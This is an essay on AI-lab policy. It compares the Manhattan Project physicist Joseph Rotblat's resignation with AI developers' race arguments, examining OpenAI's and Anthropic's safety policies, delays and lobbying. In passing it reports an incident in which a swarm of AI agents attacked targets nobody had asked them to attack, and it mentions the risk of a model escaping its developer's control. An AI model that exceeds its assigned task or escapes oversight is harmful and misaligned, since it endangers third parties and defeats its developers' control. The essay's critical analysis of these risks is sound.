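Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life, he said he could see from the beginning that his presence "was not really justified", given his reason for coming. But he couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut,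 so he kept working. When he learned in late 1944 that they had abandoned their project long before, he resigned.

Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, according to Holdren's obituary, *Retrospective*. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) describes how he suffered for it. The authorities forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going, and his belongings disappeared on the train journey home. The authorities also had a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb.

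In a 1985 essay about his departure, Rotblat wrote that the colleagues who stayed most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide what to do with the bomb.

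This is one man's account of people who made the opposite choice, and some of them may not have known what he knew about Germany. But the work went on after Germany surrendered in May 1945, when fear of a German bomb could no longer have been anyone's reason for continuing.

Some who stayed may still have been sincere about Germany. The war with Japan was killing people every day, and a scientist could have joined because of one enemy and stayed because of the other. But the second reason needs its own justification. Accepting the bomb as a defense against a German one did not mean accepting its use against a country that had none. An AI developer could change its reasons in the same way. If Chinese companies dropped out of the race, an American company might say it was continuing for the sake of medicine. Listeners would have less reason to be suspicious if it had said so all along, as Amodei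 has, but they would still have to ask whether medical benefits justify the same risks.

Rotblat passes the first test about as clearly as anyone could, but he was mistaken about the race the whole time he was at Los Alamos. By his own account, the Germans had given up long before he heard about it, so premise 1 was false even though he sincerely believed it.

Rotblat also worked for much of 1944 on the ground that he couldn't be sure. An AI developer can nearly always say it is unsure about its rivals, so the first test is hard to apply unless the developer says in advance what evidence would persuade it to stop. Rotblat did not give up the argument itself, either. He wrote in 1985 that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

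### What company policies say about rivals

AI companies have put some of their conditions in writing. A clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers what happens if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. The framework deals with severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, subject to several conditions. It must:

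- rigorously confirm that the rival has done this;
- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge the change;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted the sentence in which OpenAI said that it "may adjust our requirements". The conditions for doing so are in the next sentence of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI uses them to try to take no more risk than the argument justifies, since a company that meets them adds little to the danger the rival has already created. OpenAI also published them before it had a particular rival to respond to.

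The last condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, OpenAI requires a nine, and a careless rival releases a comparable model with a three. OpenAI could drop to a four and still meet this condition. The condition about overall risk should rule out such a large drop, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met it. If every developer adopted the same clause, they could all move down toward the least careful one, though none could use the clause to go below the rival it was responding to. Each might truthfully say that its own step added little to the total risk, like Glover's bandits, who each take one bean from every bowl.

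Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

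The reason Anthropic gives in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the race argument. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine much the same. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that it hadn't seemed to make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

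The timing counts against Anthropic on the first test. The company says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It loosened a commitment because it expected the facts to change, whereas Rotblat changed course after they had. In Anthropic's defense, a company that waited until a careless rival was ahead might have to rewrite its policy in a hurry. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them, so it did not invent the reason in 2026.

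In an appendix to its current policy, Anthropic says how it will respond to competitors once models are "highly capable", which roughly means able to replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
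| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

The first two commitments follow the logic of the race argument closely. A company with a clear lead can stop without letting anyone worse get ahead, and if all its competitors are careful, it has no careless competitor to beat. Unlike OpenAI's clause, these commitments require Anthropic to become more careful when its rivals do.

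But these commitments may seldom apply. Rivals are usually only months behind, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is about to build a similar model. A single careless competitor releases it from the second commitment. When a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the race argument describes, Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

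The question is now a near-term one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 9 Anthropic said its newest released model did not meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research, though the company was uncertain about this. The next day, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

### The November delay

The delay that Amodei announced on November 30 is better evidence about Anthropic than the policy is, because nothing in the appendix clearly required it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists what the company gave up. Anthropic is delaying pretraining by six weeks and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, so some launches have slipped. More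 than 100 employees, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, are moving to safety and security. Anthropic also gives up time by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

These are real disadvantages for a company whose rivals are close, even if the AI Futures Project is right that starting one training run six weeks late postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. They seem smaller to people who think the danger is greater. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

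In October, Amodei listed earlier sacrifices, nine according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. The largest was probably holding back Anthropic's Mythos models, which the company had in February but did not release generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that the wait had probably cost Anthropic a good part of its lead over rival models, which he put at several months. He also said that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

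He chose the list himself, so a listener would also want to know about the decisions that went the other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances dictate what it does in ways that are not obvious.

Sacrifices can also benefit the company that makes them. The Race to the Top depends on responsible practices attracting recruits, and Amodei says that customers and the press sometimes respond to them too. That weakens the sacrifices as evidence of sincerity, because the more a company gains from being seen as careful, the more reason it has to make them even if it is insincere. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and had just been through a dispute with safety advocates over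 a draft bill.

In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company is guided by the race argument. She believes that a company guided by the argument would be 60 percent likely to announce such a delay, and that a company that cared only about its reputation would be 30 percent likely to. The announcement should raise her confidence to 67 percent. If the benefit to its reputation is so large that the insincere company would be 50 percent likely to announce the delay, her confidence should rise only to about 55 percent.

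Amodei does better than Anthropic's policy on the first test, because he changed his position in public and gave his reasons. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarizes Amodei's September essay. He still thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause had been premature, since the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive people, but two developments had changed his mind about slowing down. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

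Both developments concern how dangerous the technology is. They show that Amodei responds to evidence about risk, which bears on premise 3. Nobody has yet seen what he would do if the evidence about rivals changed, as it did for Rotblat.

### Binding rules

A developer that races only because its rivals do should welcome a rule that stops them all, as Green argued from Hobbes. Critics say AI companies don't. Zalmanson complains in *The Double Language of the AI Race* that many of the companies that warn most loudly about AI also resist meaningful oversight, and says that those who want to talk about risk to society should "accept real oversight".

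Companies' records in 2025 and 2026 vary. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, while the state was still considering it. OpenAI wrote to the governor in August 2025, asking the state to treat companies as complying with its rules if they had joined certain federal or European safety arrangements. Earlier that year, OpenAI and Google had asked the federal government for relief from state laws.

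A company can want a single national rule for honest reasons, since complying with 50 different ones is expensive. The test is whether it also supports a national rule that has some force. In 2025, some politicians tried to block state AI laws without passing a federal law to replace them, and Amodei publicly opposed the attempt. A developer that backed it would have had trouble reconciling that with a claim to want everyone to slow down.

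The companies and their leaders also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes many state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees to support state candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

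On this evidence Anthropic has done more than the others to support rules that would bind it. But it also privately gave a few congressional offices a draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would have overridden some state laws.

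"Imminent" is a strict requirement here. When Amodei put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25 percent, he was not describing harm that an inspector could foresee one model causing next month. A government with only this power might be unable to stop the developments that worry him most.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft AI bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bipartisan bill, and would arguably have made it harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put proposals from earlier in the year into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. He said some of Amodei's newer ideas were not ready to become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does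 Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that nobody circulates an ideal bill, but thinks it a bad sign that Anthropic would settle for this one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company then said it would revise the draft.

Six weeks later, Amodei asked for much more. He wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and he wants limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He says federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas, with states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

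A listener could take this as a sincere change of mind or as an attempt to repair the company's reputation. The draft may be the better guide to what Anthropic would accept in a negotiation, because the company didn't expect the public to read it, but the essay is harder to take back. If Congress takes up a bill with a real speed limit, Anthropic's lobbying on that bill will be more informative than either document.

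Even a market leader's strong support for a rule can serve its own interests. A limit on the speed of development would help whichever companies were ahead when it took effect, and large companies can afford audits that would ruin small ones. Anthropic does say in its policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary costs. But a company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule bad. If premises 1 to 4 are true, the public needs such a rule, whoever profits from it.

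The test also depends on which rival the speaker fears. A company that says it is racing against China can consistently oppose a California law that would not restrain Chinese developers, but it should then support measures that would. Amodei favors one such measure, export controls on chips. Supporting them is weak evidence of sincerity, because they slow the rival and place little burden on an American AI company. Support for an agreement with China that also bound American companies would be stronger evidence. Amodei has called for coordination with China on safety, though without saying that Anthropic would stop if China did.

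### When the reason appeared, and who else may use it

OpenAI's founders had a race argument about Google, although Yudkowsky and Soares complained that nobody mentioned China when OpenAI began. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

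Altman gave the reason before the decision, in private, to someone he was trying to recruit rather than to critics. That is good evidence that it wasn't an afterthought, although he may also have chosen it because it would appeal to Musk. The change of rival from Google to China is more awkward for him. Perhaps China became the greater danger, but since his conclusion stayed the same, he should expect listeners to ask whether he would have used any rival to justify it.

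Amodei, by contrast, says he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up medical research, and worked out his views on risk afterward, so rivals can't have been his original reason for joining. He presents the Race to the Top as the reason for founding Anthropic, but his fullest account of that reason is in an essay he wrote years later, which is weaker evidence than an email from the time.

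Google could also have used Altman's argument in 2015, by saying that a new laboratory with less experience might be more dangerous than Google. A Chinese company could use it today by citing the Trump administration's stated aim of global dominance in AI. An American developer that accepts the argument for itself can't object to its form when others use it. It can only argue that the facts differ, for instance that its own safeguards are better, and the rival will probably make the same claim.

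If two developers each believe they are more careful than the other, someone else needs to judge between them. Anthropic has gone partway toward allowing this by letting evaluators work inside the company and arranging outside reviews of its risk reports. OpenAI promises to share information showing that its safeguards remain better than those of the rival it is responding to. But under both companies' policies, each company decides for itself whether its rivals are careless enough to release it from a commitment.
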